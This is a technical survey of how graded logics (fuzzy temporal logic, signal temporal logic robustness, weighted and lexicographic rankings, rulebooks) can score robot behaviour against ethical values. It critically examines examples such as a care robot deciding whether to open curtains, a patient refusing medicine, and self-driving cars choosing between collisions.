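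With the product or Łukasiewicz t-norm, repeating a partial breach can lower the score of "always", which it does not do with the minimum. A designer would want this for repeated annoyance, although Tabuada and Neider rejected t-norms other than the minimum because they can score a conjunction below both of its parts. The remedy works only for partial breaches, because a single state that scores 0 brings the whole history down to 0 under all three t-norms. Łukasiewicz also gives ten mildly annoyed states the same score as twenty.

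### Vague times and graded obligations

A temporal operator can itself be vague. *Fuzzy Time in Linear Temporal Logic* (2014), by Achille Frigeri, Liliana Pasquale and Paola Spoletini, introduces operators for expressions such as "soon" and "almost always". An event happens "soon" to degree 1 if it happens at the next step. The degree falls with each further step and reaches 0 after a number of steps that the designer sets. The value of a discounted "eventually" approaches 0 but never reaches it, so "soon" fits better when a very late delivery is worth nothing.

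"Almost always" can ignore a few bad states, with a penalty that grows with their number. Suppose a designer multiplies the degree by 0.9 for ignoring one state, 0.7 for two, 0.4 for three and 0 for more. In a history of ten states, one state at 0.5 and nine calm states at 1 give 0.9, while ten states at 0.5 give 0.5. Plain "always" gives 0.5 in both cases. However, replacing the single 0.5 with 0 still gives 0.9, because the penalty for ignoring a state doesn't depend on how bad it was.

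The numerical logics can express most of what fuzzy logic adds. In *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours*, Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues (2019) show that their logic SL[F] generalises some fuzzy temporal logics. Its graded facts can represent, for example, how high a security drone is flying. These degrees can stand for either quality or certainty, so a designer has to keep track of which is which.

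Pilar Dellunde and Lluís Godo's *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (2008) adds degrees to deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory or permitted. Its formulas can state that a norm is preferred, or probable, to at least degree *r*. The norm itself is still an ordinary true-or-false formula, so in the terms used earlier, the logic grades importance and probability but not satisfaction. For example, "The robot must not wake patients" could have a strength of 0.7, but waking one patient would violate it as completely as waking twenty.

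### A robot that opens the curtains

Most applications of fuzzy logic to robot ethics follow the same method, which *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes in general form. The designer scores each option on dimensions such as privacy and fairness, combines the scores with fuzzy "if … then" rules, and converts the result back into a single number (defuzzification). The system then uses that number to choose an action. The definition does not specify which t-norm, the fuzzy version of "and", to use.

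Assadi and Inverardi work through the most detailed example of a robot following a fuzzy ethical rule. The rule comes from Townsend and colleagues (2022), who call such rules SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. A care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, it should open them anyway. Assadi and Inverardi find chains of "unless" ambiguous and rewrite the rule as a series of tests:

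1. If the user is dressed, open the curtains.
2. Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, leave them closed.
3. Otherwise, open them.

The robot decides whether the user is dressed by adding up scores that the user has given to types of clothing. In the example, a dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4, socks or a hat 0.1 and jewellery 0. The user counts as dressed once the total reaches 0.8. Only the highest score within each type counts, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. A T-shirt and trousers total 0.9, which is enough.

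The paper presents these scores as degrees of possibility, a concept from possibility theory, another of Zadeh's theories. There, the possibility of several alternatives together is the maximum of their separate possibilities. A T-shirt and trousers would then score only 0.5 together, so a person wearing separates could never count as dressed. Adding the scores gives a more sensible answer but departs from possibility theory.

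The distress score depends on age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Membership functions grade each input under three labels, such as low, medium and high. A typical rule is that if the user is old and the other three inputs are all high, distress is high. The rule's "and" takes the minimum, so its weight is the lowest membership degree among its four conditions. Each rule outputs 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. The distress score is the average of these outputs, weighted by the rules' weights.

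In the worked example this score is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 cut-off for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

### How well does the curtain rule work?

The calculation uses degrees until the final decision, which is all-or-nothing. The robot opens the curtains for an undressed user with a distress score of 0.61 but not for one with 0.59. Some cut-off is unavoidable if the robot can only open the curtains or leave them closed, but the rule has separate cut-offs for clothing and distress, so the two degrees are never weighed against each other. The curtains therefore stay closed for a user whose clothes score 0.7 and whose distress scores 0.59, yet open for a naked user with a distress score of 0.61, who can then be seen from the street. Assadi and Inverardi describe the robot as dynamically balancing privacy against health and autonomy,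 but it would do that only if being nearly dressed lowered the distress needed to open the curtains.

The cut-off of 0.6 is also hard to justify. The paper's reason for it is that scores above 0.6 come mainly from rules for high distress. But under its formula, if only the rules for medium and high distress apply, the two contribute equally at 0.65. A score of 0.635 would then mean that the medium rules had 55% of the weight and the high rules 45%. The paper doesn't show how 0.635 was calculated, so a reader cannot check which rules applied.

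The paper's count of possible rules also needs correcting before anyone builds the robot. The paper gives 3⁵, or 243, but four inputs with three labels each allow only 3⁴, or 81, combinations. The larger number includes all three possible outputs for each combination, but a consistent set of rules assigns only one.

A more serious fault is that the dressing algorithm uses scores, rather than types, to identify clothes it has already counted. If a user gave 0.5 to both tops and trousers, the algorithm would ignore one of them and stop at 0.5, although the total is 1. If followed exactly as written, it fails even on the paper's own scores. With trousers at 0.5 and a T-shirt at 0.4, listed in that order, it counts the trousers, then uses its second and last round to remove them from the list, so it never reaches the T-shirt and classifies the user as undressed. A programmer could fix this in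 a few minutes, but a simple test would have revealed it.

Assadi and Inverardi report no user study, so it is unknown whether people in care homes would agree with the robot's verdicts. They reviewed earlier work and found it mostly conceptual or limited to assessing risks. They conclude that fully implemented and validated fuzzy ethical decision-making remains unexplored, and their own paper does not yet provide it.

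For a planner like that of Grandi and colleagues, the more basic gap is that it doesn't grade behavior over time. The curtain rule grades the conditions for a single decision, but it gives no degree to a history in which the robot exposed an undressed user once, or every morning for a month. A designer could evaluate "always" over graded facts supplied by the membership functions, but nobody in this line of work seems to have done so.

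### A patient who refuses medicine

Several other papers share an example that Dyoub and Lisi adapted from a medical ethics program by Anderson, Anderson and Armen. In it, a care robot brings a competent adult her medicine and she refuses it. The robot can accept her decision, try again later or try again now.

Dyoub and Lisi's system first estimates the risk of physical harm from the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition, then chooses an action based on the level of risk. Each rule has a certainty factor, which measures the experts' confidence in it. To test the system, Dyoub and Lisi compare its conclusions with those a medical expert expects. In one test, "severe" applies to degree 0.9 and "bad mental condition" to degree 0.8, and the expert expects "high risk" to apply to a degree above 0.7. The system takes the minimum, 0.8, and multiplies it by a certainty factor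 of 0.9, which gives 0.72, so the rule passes. With the product in place of the minimum, the result would be 0.648, and with the Łukasiewicz t-norm it would be 0.63, so the rule would fail. In a second test, the system reaches 0.64 where the expert again expects more than 0.7, and Dyoub and Lisi conclude that their rules need correcting.

They also translate the rules into a Petri net, a kind of diagram that a computer can search for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. This check is an advantage of writing ethical knowledge as a short list of rules. The check can show that the rules are consistent with one another, but not that they are ethically right.

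*ff4ERA* (Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi, 2025) assesses three risks together, putting physical harm at 78%, loss of trust at 65% and violation of the patient's autonomy at 25%. It calculates a final score for each risk by multiplying its level by the system's certainty and by a weight for importance. The weights come from comparisons by a single assumed expert, who rates harm about three times as important as autonomy and five times as important as trust. Using the middle value of each comparison, the weights are roughly 0.64 for harm, 0.26 for autonomy and 0.10 for trust, and the final score for physical harm is more than seven times as high as either of the others.

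The multiplication combines severity and certainty, which a designer has good reason to keep separate. A grave risk that the system is unsure about can get the same score as a slight risk that it is sure about. For autonomy, the multiplication also moves the score in the wrong direction. The certainty of 0.648 is the system's confidence that the violation is *low*, so the risk score rises as the system becomes more certain that autonomy is safe. The figure of 25% is doubtful too. The paper lists the degrees for this risk as 0 for low, 0.25 for medium and 0.5 for high, and its defuzzification method would turn those into a risk above 50%.

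Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, try to avoid weighting ethical principles. Their system builds arguments from the principles "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently", but gives weights only to facts. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it relies on, so this system also uses the minimum. In their example, the risk of harm is 0.7 and the patient's reluctance is 0.9, so the argument for not giving the medicine is slightly stronger. The system presents this result to a human, who can overrule it.

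Leaving the final decision to a person is sensible when the numbers are this uncertain. However, the comparison works only if a reluctance of 0.9 matters more than a risk of 0.7, and treating the two scales as equal already weights the principles. The recommendation would also reverse if the risk were 0.95, the value the same paper gives elsewhere for a patient with the same severity and mental condition.

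The latest version of Dyoub and Lisi's system, described in *fEDM+* (2026), makes such disagreements visible. It labels every rule with the principles behind it, so it can report how much autonomy or beneficence contributed to a recommendation. Dyoub and Lisi compare its output with the expectations of a patient advocate, a doctor and a hospital ethics board, and count the output as valid if, for every input, at least one of the three accepts it within a set tolerance. This test allows for reasonable disagreement, but it is lenient, because adding another viewpoint can only make it easier to pass.

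### Half-true contradictions

Philosophers have long doubted that vagueness is a matter of degrees of truth. The best-known objection comes from Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Suppose a user in a bathrobe is dressed to degree 0.5. "Not dressed" then also has degree 0.5, and so does "dressed and not dressed", because "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees. But a contradiction should be plainly false, however unclear the case is.

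One reply is to use a different "and". Under Łukasiewicz's "and", "dressed and not dressed" gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and every other statement of the form "*p* and not *p*" also gets 0. But "dressed and dressed" gets 0 as well, though it only repeats a claim that is half true. Any "and" calculated only from the degrees must give these two sentences the same value, because both combine 0.5 with 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic allows the minimum as a second kind of "and", which correctly gives the repetition 0.5, but then somebody has to decide which "and" each sentence contains.

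Other defenders of degrees accept that a contradiction can be half true. People do say of a borderline case that it is and it isn't. In an experiment David Ripley published in 2011, many participants agreed that a circle at a moderate distance from a square both was and was not near it. This makes half-true contradictions less absurd as an account of how people talk, though people may mean something else, for instance that the circle is near in one respect and not in another.

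The dispute matters for a planner because a plan can score above 0 by partly satisfying two values that contradict each other. Suppose one value is that a door is always open, and another is that it is closed at some point. No all-or-nothing plan can satisfy both. If "open" comes in degrees and "and" is the minimum, the best plan is to leave the door half open the whole time, which satisfies the pair to degree 0.5. That might be a good compromise for a window in a stuffy ward, but a half-open fire door blocks the way and still lets smoke through. Under the Łukasiewicz "and", every plan scores 0 for this pair, which reveals the conflict but gives the planner no basis for choosing.

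Critics also object that a degree such as 0.635 is far too exact for a word as vague as "distressed". Fuzzy logicians usually answer that the numbers are a convenient model and that often only their order matters. That is true of comparisons that use only the minimum and maximum, but the sizes of the numbers also affect the ranking when a comparison uses products, sums or averages. All the care-robot systems except that of Baldi and colleagues use at least one of those three operations.

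Fine's own theory does not use degrees. A vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Dressed and not dressed" is false on every precise meaning of "dressed", so it is false. The care robot could use the same idea by testing a range of thresholds for "dressed", say from 0.7 to 0.9. A T-shirt and trousers pass at every threshold, a hat alone fails at every threshold, and sleepwear, at 0.8, passes at some and fails at others. For sleepwear, the robot could ask the user before opening the curtains.

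## Can the distance from a violation measure how well a value is met?

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, takes its degrees from physical measurements, whereas fuzzy logic requires the designer to draw a curve for every vague word. STL's atomic statements compare a measured quantity with a bound, as in "the clearance is at least 1 metre". The distance between the two gives a score called robustness, which is positive if the robot meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if it falls short. Engineers developed robustness to test and control machines, and it works less well for grading ethical values.

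### How robustness works

An STL formula describes signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or speed. Each atomic statement has the form *f*(*x*) ≥ 0, where *f* is a function of the measurements *x*. A rule to keep at least 1 metre from people becomes "clearance − 1 ≥ 0". The temporal operators can have time limits, so F[0,10] destination means the robot arrives within ten minutes.

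Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both satisfy the same requirement, but one of them only just does so, and a little random noise makes it fail. They define robustness as the size of the disturbance that a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. This is hard to calculate directly, so they estimate it by working up from the smallest parts of the formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, define the STL version as follows:

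- *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 scores the value of *f*(*x*) at that moment.
- ¬φ scores minus the score of φ.
- The other operators work as in LTL[F], but within their time limits. "And" and "always" take the lowest score, and "or" and "eventually" take the highest.

The score is sound: a positive score guarantees that the formula is true, and a negative score guarantees that it is false. A score of zero does not determine which it is. For example, a robot exactly 1 metre away satisfies "at least 1 metre" and violates "more than 1 metre", but it scores 0 for both. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, which, taken literally, means that a formula and its negation can both be satisfied. Other researchers count zero as a violation.

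### Keeping one metre away

Suppose a robot must always keep at least 1 metre from people, and it records its clearance at four moments:

| Run | Clearances (metres) | Margins | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| never too close | 1.5, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| too close once | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 1.4 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 | −0.2 |
| too close throughout | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 |

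The first score means that the robot obeyed the rule as long as its sensor was wrong by less than 20 centimetres. With a 20-metre limit around the operating theatre, using the horn at 20.1 metres scores 0.1 and using it at 19.9 metres scores −0.1. The verdicts still differ, but the hospital can see from the scores that a small error in position could reverse them.

The second and third runs tie because "always" again registers only the worst moment.

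### Scores that take account of time

Donzé and Maler also define time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. One version covers delays and another covers events that happen earlier. Suppose blood is due within ten minutes. If it arrives after nine, it scores 1 on the version for delays, because a further delay of less than a minute would still be acceptable. If it arrives after 12, it scores −2 on the other version, because it needed to arrive two minutes sooner. Unlike the single fact "delayed", these scores show how many minutes late the blood was. However, they don't show which of the two runs that came too close did so more often.

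Other researchers replace the minimum with an average or a sum. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) averages over time, and *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) proposes a cumulative score. If a designer added up the shortfalls in the table, the total would be 0.2 for the robot that came too close once and 0.8 for the one that was always too close. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator to the language itself for the total time that a condition holds.

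*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) averages over the parts of a formula as well as over time. The method first rescales every measurement to run from −1 to 1 and halves the margins. If "always φ" is violated at any moment, its score is the average of all the margins, with every positive margin counted as 0. If it is never violated, the method adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. "And" is scored the same way across the parts of a formula. The score has the same sign as ordinary robustness, so it is also sound.

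When clearances of 0 to 2 metres are rescaled in this way, the robot that came too close once has a margin of −0.1 at that moment. Its score is −0.1/4, or −0.025, while the robot that was always too close scores −0.1. The average breaks the tie, but it also moves the score for the same breach closer to zero in a longer run. If the first robot then spent 36 more moments in an empty corridor, its score would improve to −0.0025, although it had treated the person no better. Adding satisfied values to a formula has the same effect. A violation that scores −0.4 alone scores −0.2 when joined by "and" to one satisfied value, and −0.04 when joined to nine.

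Averaging also changes the meaning of "eventually". Mehdipour and colleagues describe their version as rewarding a robot for satisfying a requirement as early and for as long as possible. A robot told to check on a patient at some point would therefore score higher for staying at the bedside, whether or not the patient wanted company.

The researchers tested whether the new averaged score leads to plans that withstand disturbance. A simulated robot had to visit one small square region within steps 1 to 5 and another within steps 6 to 10. The plan that maximised a smoothed version of ordinary robustness visited the centre of each region for a single step. The plan that maximised the averaged score stayed in the first region for two steps and in the second for three. The researchers then added random noise to the robot's controls and ran 100 simulations with different amounts of noise. The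 first plan failed in 58% of them and the second in 41%.

That is a clear improvement, though it comes from a single simple task, and the paper does not give the amount of noise added. The comparison was also with smoothed robustness, which is easier to optimise than the exact score but only approximates it. The experiment supports averaging as a way to make plans more reliable, but it was not designed to show that a higher score means a plan is ethically better.

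### Is a margin a moral degree?

Robustness measures how much the world could change before the verdict changed, which is different from how well a robot treats people. A robot that stays 10 metres away scores 9 on the one-metre rule and one that stays 2 metres away scores 1, but the first is not nine times as considerate. If the first robot is carrying a patient's medicine, it is less considerate, because the patient cannot reach the tray, yet a planner that maximised robustness would still choose the 10-metre distance.

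Margins can also mislead below the limit. A robot that moves from 0.8 to 0.6 metres from a person lowers its score by 0.2, and so does one that moves from 0.2 metres to contact, but only the second hits someone.

A designer can correct this by choosing a different function, since any function with the right sign gives the same verdicts. For example, "clearance − 1" and "clearance² − 1" are positive in exactly the same situations, but at 2 metres the first gives 1 and the second gives 3. The designer could stop rewarding extra distance beyond 1.5 metres and make the penalty grow steeply near contact. The score might then be a reasonable measure of how well the value is met, but the designer would have supplied the moral judgement, just as with a membership function in fuzzy logic. The score would also no longer measure how many centimetres of sensor error the verdict can tolerate.

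The score can even depend on how the designer writes the formula, although a moral degree should not change when someone expresses the same value in different words. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal is 2 units from a violation. But it is only 1 unit from the nearest edge of each range, and the score for "or" is the larger of the two margins, which is 1. If the designer wrote the requirement as the single range from −2 to 2, the score would be 2. In a second example, the signal must be either at least 0 or at most 0. No signal could violate this, yet the score is 0.

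This problem does not affect every formula. Fainekos and Pappas prove that when a signal satisfies a formula that uses only "and" and "always", such as the one-metre rule, the score is the exact distance from a violation.

### Metres and decibels

Combining values that have different units is harder. Suppose the delivery robot must keep 1 metre from people and also stay below 60 decibels. Plan A keeps a clearance of 1.5 metres and reaches 50 decibels, so its margins are 0.5 metres and 10 decibels. Plan B keeps 1.8 metres and reaches 58 decibels, so its margins are 0.8 metres and 2 decibels. "And" takes the smaller number, but which number is smaller depends on the units:

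| How the designer measures the margins | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| metres and decibels | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| centimetres and decibels | 10 | 2 | A |
| fractions of a 2-metre range and a 40-decibel range | 0.25 | 0.05 | A |
| fractions of a 20-metre range and a 40-decibel range | 0.025 | 0.04 | B |

Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres reverses the robot's choice, although both plans stay the same. The minimum of a value in metres and a value in decibels therefore has no ethical meaning until the designer puts both on a common scale.

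Mehdipour and colleagues make a similar point about a robot whose position must be above 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, and whose battery must be above 30%. At position 6, the combined score is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%. They conclude that rescaling is essential in practice, but the last two rows of the table show that it is not enough, because the result depends on the range the designer chooses. Dividing by the range assumes that the full range of clearance matters as much as the full range of noise. Using a sensor with a range of 20 metres instead of 2 would then make each metre of clearance count a tenth as much, with no ethical reason for the change.

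The designer can avoid comparing distances in different units, such as decibels and metres, by giving each value its own place in a priority order, as Halder and colleagues do for traffic rules. Without such an order, someone has to decide how to convert one unit into the other.

### Values with no margin

Some values cannot be satisfied with any margin. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of toys that two children have, the designer can write equality as −|*a* − *b*| ≥ 0. A 3–2 split then scores −1, a 4–1 split −3 and a 5–0 split −5, which is a sensible ranking. But a perfectly equal division scores 0, the only score that doesn't show whether the formula is satisfied. Relaxing the rule to "the difference is at most 1" raises the score of an equal division to 1, but a 3–2 split then scores 0.

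Consent and honesty may have no measurable margin, since the difference between agreeing to an examination and refusing it is not a distance. Donzé and Maler treat true-or-false facts as 1 and −1, so a formula made only of such facts always scores 1 or −1, and satisfaction is again all-or-nothing. Mixing these facts with measurements produces arbitrary comparisons. Under the one-metre rule, touching someone also scores −1, so examining a patient without consent would count as no worse than bumping into them.

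A designer might instead use a program's estimate of the probability that a patient agreed. The margin would then reflect this estimated probability, not how fully the patient consented. To grade how well the patient understood the examination, the designer would need a way to measure understanding and a level that counts as enough.

### Drones, corridors and traffic

The closest applications to robot ethics concern distance, speed and timing, which are easier to measure. In *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2025) plan the flight of a drone that hands tools to a worker on a power line. Their formula requires the drone to avoid obstacles and never approach the worker from behind. The drone must also approach from a direction the worker prefers, wait in front of the worker for a set time before the handover,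 and limit its flight and propeller speeds when near the worker. The planner looks for a flight that has a high robustness score and uses little energy. A separate calculation estimates the risk of a violation if the worker is not standing exactly as expected.

The researchers tested the system only in simulation, so the comfort score reflects limits they chose, not anyone's experience of the drone. They argue that a physically safe drone may not feel safe, citing work by van Waveren and colleagues, who adjusted a drone's minimum distance and braking to each user's safety ratings.

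Some work on social navigation uses levels of true-or-false requirements instead of robustness. *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) gives a robot rules about personal space and about keeping away from people's activities, and arranges them in four levels. At the first level the robot satisfies every rule, and at the last two it only has to avoid collisions and arrive on time. Because each requirement is either met or not, the levels do not measure how far a robot intrudes on someone's space.

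In driving, *ScenicRules* (2026) describes robustness as a measure of the degree of a violation. It also describes an "error value" that adds a fixed weight for each objective a car violates. In its example, a collision adds 8 and insufficient clearance on the right adds 1, so the total is 9. Because the weights are fixed, the total would be the same whether the collision was a gentle bump or a crash at full speed.

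### Do people agree with the scores?

None of these studies tests whether people think a robot with a higher robustness score has respected a value better. The nearest comparison is *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), which collected 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which of two drives they preferred. The study used the answers to compare a hand-written set of ranked driving rules with models that had learned from the data. Such preferences can show whether a score puts drives in the same order as people do, but not whether a score of −0.4 is twice as bad as −0.2, which matters when a planner averages or adds scores.

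Other studies collected judgements that researchers could compare with robustness. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), trained raters scored possible routes for a car from 0 to 10, taking points off for faults such as breaking traffic laws. In *Intent-Handover* (2025), 30 people rated trust, perceived safety and comfort after a robot handed them objects. Some versions of the robot ignored which part of an object a person needs to hold, and could grip scissors by the blade. The study compared the robot's versions with one another but did not compare the ratings with a robustness margin.

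Researchers have also checked true-or-false verdicts against human ones. *SafeManip* (2026) uses LTLf formulas to find unsafe behaviour by robots that handle objects, and compares the results with 100 cases that people had confirmed. The verdicts agreed in every case when one tolerance was 20 video frames or less, but in only 75% of cases when it was 40 or more. People's judgements can therefore help a designer set a threshold, but this comparison did not measure how serious each violation was.

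People's behavior is weaker evidence than their judgments of what is acceptable. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers departed from the safe-distance rule significantly more than from speed limits. This could mean that drivers consider small breaches of the distance rule harmless, or only that they find distances harder to judge.

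## How can graded values be ranked by priority?

In the planner of Grandi and colleagues, lesser values matter only when plans tie at the higher levels. Such ties are common when every value is either true or false, but rare when values come in degrees. If one plan scores 0.901 for safety and another scores 0.900, the planner chooses the first, however rude the robot's behavior would be, even if its sensors are too inaccurate to detect the difference. If safety scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and recorded to three decimal places, two unrelated plans would tie about once in a thousand comparisons, so courtesy would almost never affect the choice.

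### Ignoring small differences

The obvious repair is to treat two safety scores as tied if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Consider three plans and a tolerance of 0.05:

| Plan | Safety | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.8 |

Plan B beats plan A, because their safety scores are within 0.05 of each other and B is more courteous. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because A's safety score is 0.08 higher. Whichever plan the robot picks, another beats it, so a search that keeps switching to a better plan could cycle forever.

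A smaller tolerance still allows a circle of preferences, only a longer one. Take 81 plans whose safety falls from 0.90 to 0.82 in steps of 0.001, while courtesy rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps. If a difference of 0.001 in safety is too small to matter, each plan ranks above the one before it because it is more courteous. A consistent ranking must then put the last plan above the first, although it is 0.08 less safe. The designer therefore has to let courtesy outweigh a large loss of safety, let at least one loss of 0.001 in safety outweigh the gain in courtesy, or give up a consistent ranking.

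The robot can avoid the circle by finding the highest safety score available, discarding every plan that scores more than 0.05 below it, and choosing the most courteous of the rest. This rule limits the safety lost in any single choice to 0.05. Given all three plans, the robot keeps A and B and chooses B. But if A is unavailable, the highest safety score is 0.86, so the robot keeps C and chooses it. Its choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though it doesn't carry out A in either case.

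This could matter halfway through a delivery. Suppose B and C both start by going left, and A by going right. The robot chooses B and goes left, which rules out A. If it then plans again by the same rule, it switches to C, which it rejected at the start as too unsafe. The choice also depends on how thorough the search is, since a planner that never found A would choose C from the beginning.

Fixed bands give a consistent ranking. The designer divides the safety scale in advance, for example at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and treats plans in the same band as equally safe. A plan's band depends only on its own score, so the ranking can't be circular, and removing one plan never changes the order of the others. However, a tiny difference in safety decides the ranking when it crosses a boundary. A score of 0.900 ties with 0.901 but beats 0.899, however the plans compare on lower-priority values. Moving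 the boundaries can also change the winner. With these bands, A wins because each plan is in a different band. With boundaries at 0.805, 0.855 and 0.905, A and B share a band and B wins.

Thresholds of this kind are still used in automated driving. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for judging a car's behaviour, each with a true-or-false test for a violation, and tightens some of the limits by a factor of 1.25. The permitted distance from a recorded path shrinks from 3 metres to 2.4, so a car 2.5 metres away meets the original limit but violates the tighter one.

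### When can weights reproduce strict priority?

With a weighted sum, a tiny change in a score makes only a tiny change in the total. If courtesy has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of *W*, moving from A to B, or from B to C, subtracts 0.04*W* for safety and adds 0.3 for courtesy. The robot therefore chooses A if *W* is above 7.5 and C if it is below.

The drawback, as with true-or-false values, is that enough small courtesies can outweigh safety. A large enough safety weight prevents this if safety moves in steps. Suppose any two plans either tie on safety or differ by at least δ, and the weighted total of all the lower values lies between 0 and *L*. A safer plan then gains at least *W*δ on safety and loses at most *L* on everything else. If *W*δ > *L*, the safer plan always wins, and if safety ties, the lower values decide. With ten lower values of weight 1, *L* is 10, and the safety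 weight has to be larger than:

| Safety score | Step δ | *W* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| true or false | 1 | 10 |
| two decimal places | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| three decimal places | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| any real number | none | no weight is enough |

The error value in *ScenicRules* meets this condition. A rule with *m* less important rules has a weight of 2ᵐ, while the weights of those rules total at most 2ᵐ − 1. These weights are large enough because every violation counts in full, so scores change in steps of 1. With finer steps, the weights soon become unmanageable. Twelve priority levels with one value each, all scored to two decimal places, would need a top weight about 10²² times the bottom one. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the lowest values would be lost to rounding.

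If scores can be any real numbers, no formula can turn strict priority into a single number. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) credit this result to the economist Gérard Debreu. If such a formula existed, then for each safety score, a plan with full courtesy would get a higher number than a plan with none, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different safety scores could not overlap, because every plan with the higher safety score would rank above every plan with the lower one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 1, but there are fewer.

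Penlington and colleagues therefore move gradually towards strict priority. The standard method minimises the violation of the most important rule, then that of the next rule without making the first any worse, and so on. Because the early stages ignore the lower rules, the search can get stuck on a poor plan. Penlington and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of all the violations and slowly increase the ratio between the weights. They prove that for any two plans, the sum gives the same ranking as strict priority once the ratio is large enough. The ratio needed depends on the plans, and in general no finite ratio is enough for all of them.

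They tested both methods in simulation on driving scenes from a Waymo dataset, using five rules. They treated differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as ties, which cannot make the ranking circular when only two methods are compared. The methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes. In 15 variants of a scene where another vehicle cuts in and brakes, the new method did better in 13, usually because it changed lane instead of waiting in the queue.

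The experiment provides weaker evidence about strict priority than about search. Under the published schedule, each rule ended up with only about 2.2 times the weight of the rule below it, so gains on a lower rule can easily outweigh losses on a higher one. In the 15 cut-in variants, the average violation of the most important rule, the collision rule, was 0.0038 with the new method and about 0.00006 with the standard method. Comparing the methods' average violations in order of priority would therefore favour the standard method.

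### Floors and rulebooks

Another option is to set a minimum safety score and optimise the other values among the plans that meet it. With a minimum of 0.85, C is excluded and B ranks first on courtesy. However, safety above the minimum doesn't affect the ranking, so a plan with a safety score of 0.86 would beat one with 0.99 if it were even slightly more courteous. The designer also has to specify what the robot should do when no plan meets the minimum.

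Rulebooks measure how badly each plan violates a set of rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule assigns a number to every possible course of events, where 0 means full compliance and larger numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision will at least slow down.

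A rulebook is a finite set of such rules ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a more important rule that it violates less. When the rules are strictly ranked from first to last, this is the lexicographic order. When they are true-or-false rules arranged in levels, it is the inclusion order of Grandi and colleagues. The designer may also add up the violations of equally ranked rules, using positive weights, which makes more outcomes comparable without changing the priority of rules above and below them.

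All compliant outcomes score 0, so ties become common again and the lower rules can decide between those outcomes. But the original problem returns when every outcome breaks a rule. If a corridor is so narrow that the delivery robot has to pass within 1 metre of someone, a clearance of 0.801 metres beats 0.800, however much noise or delay the extra millimetre causes.

In one of the nuTonomy tests, ranking some collisions as worse than others changed which vehicle the car hit. The researchers made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. The violation score was the expected speed at impact. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When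 the researchers gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher expected speed. Under strict priority, it would make the same choice no matter how much higher the expected speed of the blameless collision was.

In 2019, Censi and colleagues reported that the cars' software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a rulebook of three traffic rules with a robustness score. It also notes that a planner which looks only a short way ahead can remain fully compliant until a breach becomes unavoidable. A good ranking of histories is therefore of limited use if the planner scores only their first few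 seconds.

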